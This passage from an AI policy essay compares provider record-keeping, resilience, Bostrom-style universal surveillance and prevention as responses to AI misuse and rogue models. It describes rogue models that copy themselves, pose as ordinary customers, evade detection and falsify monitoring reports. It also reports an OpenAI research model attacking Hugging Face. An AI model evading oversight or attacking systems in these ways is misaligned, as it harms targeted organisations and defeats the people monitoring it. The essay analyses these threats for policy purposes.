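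In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan ask people who want strong restrictions on AI to state where they would stop. They expect that without a stated limit, governments will demand more power as AI becomes more capable. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

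The cost of mass surveillance used to give people some protection from it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that this protection will soon disappear, because a given level of AI ability gets about ten times cheaper every year. He estimates that by 2030 the American government might be able to understand what is happening everywhere in the country for less than the cost of remodelling the White House, which would leave political norms as the only barrier.

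Alexander replies to such worries that banks already know who sold him a sandwich, and that the Trump administration introduced several chip rules in January 2026, including checks on chip buyers' own customers, with little public protest. This is a good argument that registering chips would add little to existing surveillance, but it does little to justify monitoring the content of computing jobs, because one intrusive bank rule is no reason to add another intrusion.

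### Targeted records with legal limits

One response to the gap is to accept that some situations need provider records and to write strict rules for using them. American law already requires a business that receives more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction to file a report, which tells the government about that payment without opening all the business's accounts. A rule for compute providers might work like this:

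1. The provider keeps records of accounts, payments, internet addresses and chip use for a fixed period.
2. After a victim reports an attack, the provider searches those records for the account responsible and any accounts linked to it.
3. An investigator who wants to read what is on a server gets a warrant for that server.
4. The provider publishes how many searches it has made, and a court or independent office checks for abuse.

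No one would read an innocent customer's data without a specific reason. The main changes from current practice would be a duty to search that data and a way to warn other providers.

This response assumes that the model will make a detectable mistake while the damage is still small. That assumption is reasonable for the models of 2026, which scanned thousands of targets, used stolen credentials and set off alarms. It is less reasonable for a model that can behave like an ordinary customer for months. The response also assumes that the model cannot access the provider's records, which is doubtful at small providers with weak security.

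The amount of harm that a few copies could do matters even more. Investigators can wait for the first victim's report if ten copies can at most steal money or damage some companies' files, but waiting would be too late if ten copies can cause a catastrophe in a single step.

### Resilience and defending AI systems

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience doesn't depend on finding the attacker or even knowing what kind of attacker it is, so it needs no surveillance of the public.

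Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. When programs called worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, software companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people who reported flaws, and distributed fixes faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws automatically have worked at a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have gained more from these tools than attackers because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that 15-year-olds could for a time bring down major websites. They also think that schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended against AI.

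Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to widely available ones. Governments and companies could use this time to repair critical software, prepare for attacks on infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment against epidemics. She supports modest delays in releasing models because they lengthen the buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between leading and publicly available models at a few months at most, which is very little time to improve the security of every hospital.

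Both arguments concern people who misuse AI, not rogue AI, and Toner says that hers doesn't cover AI takeover. She writes that we have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but no experience with machines more capable than ourselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines.

Some of the argument still applies to rogue models, since repairing a security flaw keeps out both rogue models and human thieves. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents without knowing what was attacking it. Defenders would also have far more computing power than a model on a few rented servers. Sastry and colleagues recommend using large, well-regulated datacenters to develop defences against whatever people run on chips that nobody can regulate.

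The adaptation buffer applies less well here, because it depends on a dangerous ability first appearing in a model under someone's control. If the leading model itself goes rogue, outsiders get no buffer. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody outside OpenAI could have practised defending against it.

Resilience therefore depends on the assumptions that a rogue model is not much stronger than the models defending against it, and that people can recover from what a few copies do. The second is fairly safe for deleted files, if there are backups, but harder to judge for biological weapons. Sastry and colleagues note that a specialised model might need very little computing power to identify a new pathogen, so limiting the number of copies would offer no protection. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker would still need materials, specialised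 equipment and practical skill, and that companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA. These obstacles would also slow a rogue model, which would need a laboratory or people willing to help it.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

If a handful of attackers could destroy civilization and no defence could stop them, ordinary policing would not be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this possibility by imagining that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nobody could remove these materials from every home, and sooner or later someone would build a bomb.

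His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually reach a level that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. The present world has three features that would leave it exposed:

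- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate on the gravest problems.
- People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that last group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each could destroy a city, punishing them afterward would be useless, and states would have to stop every attempt in advance.

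He describes a system that might achieve this, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI programs examine the recordings as they arrive and alert an officer if the wearer does something suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Bostrom's paper argues about what people might need to accept if the danger were real. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he barely discusses the drawbacks of such a system because he considers them well known. He also describes narrower measures for some dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of selling DNA-making machines to anyone. This resembles a rule that keeps advanced chips with registered providers.

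The economist Robin Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He also thinks that extreme cases are a poor guide to policy, and that Bostrom should have looked for new dangers of stronger government as carefully as for new benefits. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the benefits and drawbacks of worldwide surveillance and concludes that it isn't currently a good idea.

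In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković worries that surveillance could create the people it is supposed to catch. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity because of totalitarian persecution. Ćirković proposes studying which future technologies are dangerous before anyone develops them, and resisting totalitarianism so that fewer people want to cause destruction.

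Some of these replies apply to rogue AI better than others. Hanson's point about data concerns human attackers, and a model that can copy itself might not stay a small group for long. Persecution can't embitter a model in the way Ćirković describes, but it could make some people willing to help one.

The objections to mass surveillance are stronger when the threat is a rogue model. Bostrom's tags monitor people, but a rogue model could act without anyone's help, so a similar system would have to monitor computers instead. If the dangerous model needed a server of datacenter chips, a registry and inspections of AI chip owners would be enough, and phones would not need to be monitored. Monitoring every device would make sense only if a model small enough to run on a home computer could do catastrophic harm.

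A model that capable might also falsify the reports from the computer it runs on. Universal monitoring would therefore work best against weak models, which give the least reason for it. The monitoring would also depend on AI programs to examine the reports, and a misaligned one would have access to nearly every computer in the world.

### Prevention before deployment

Someone who finds both resilience and universal surveillance unconvincing may conclude that the only good answer is to prevent dangerous models from being built. This is close to MIRI's view.

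Prevention is based on the most pessimistic assumptions about a rogue model, namely that it would be too strong for defenders to contain and that even a few copies could be disastrous. Under those assumptions, finding 99% of the copies isn't good enough. But if they are too pessimistic, the world would give up a great deal of useful AI to avoid something that security teams and investigators could have handled.

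Anyone who chooses prevention must still rely on provider records and resilience to deal with models that people have already downloaded. That may be acceptable if existing models can do only limited harm. Prevention would also have to take effect before companies use a new model internally, since a rogue deployment could begin inside the company without any public release.

The promise to avoid mass surveillance also becomes harder to keep over time. Plan A's estimate that secret training would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers is based on current training methods. If better methods cut the computing needed to a tenth, the same model would take 0.5% to 1% of them. Plan A would require developers to publish their research, which would spread those methods. MIRI wants to ban such research instead, which would limit the need for monitoring but restrict what scientists may study.

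MIRI accepts that even this can't last indefinitely and that people will need another solution. It raises the possibility of making humans smarter, which could help them solve the alignment problem. Governments that acted early could gain time for such work by monitoring a few factories and datacenters. If they waited until a home computer could train a dangerous model, they would have to monitor home computers or give up on preventing such training.
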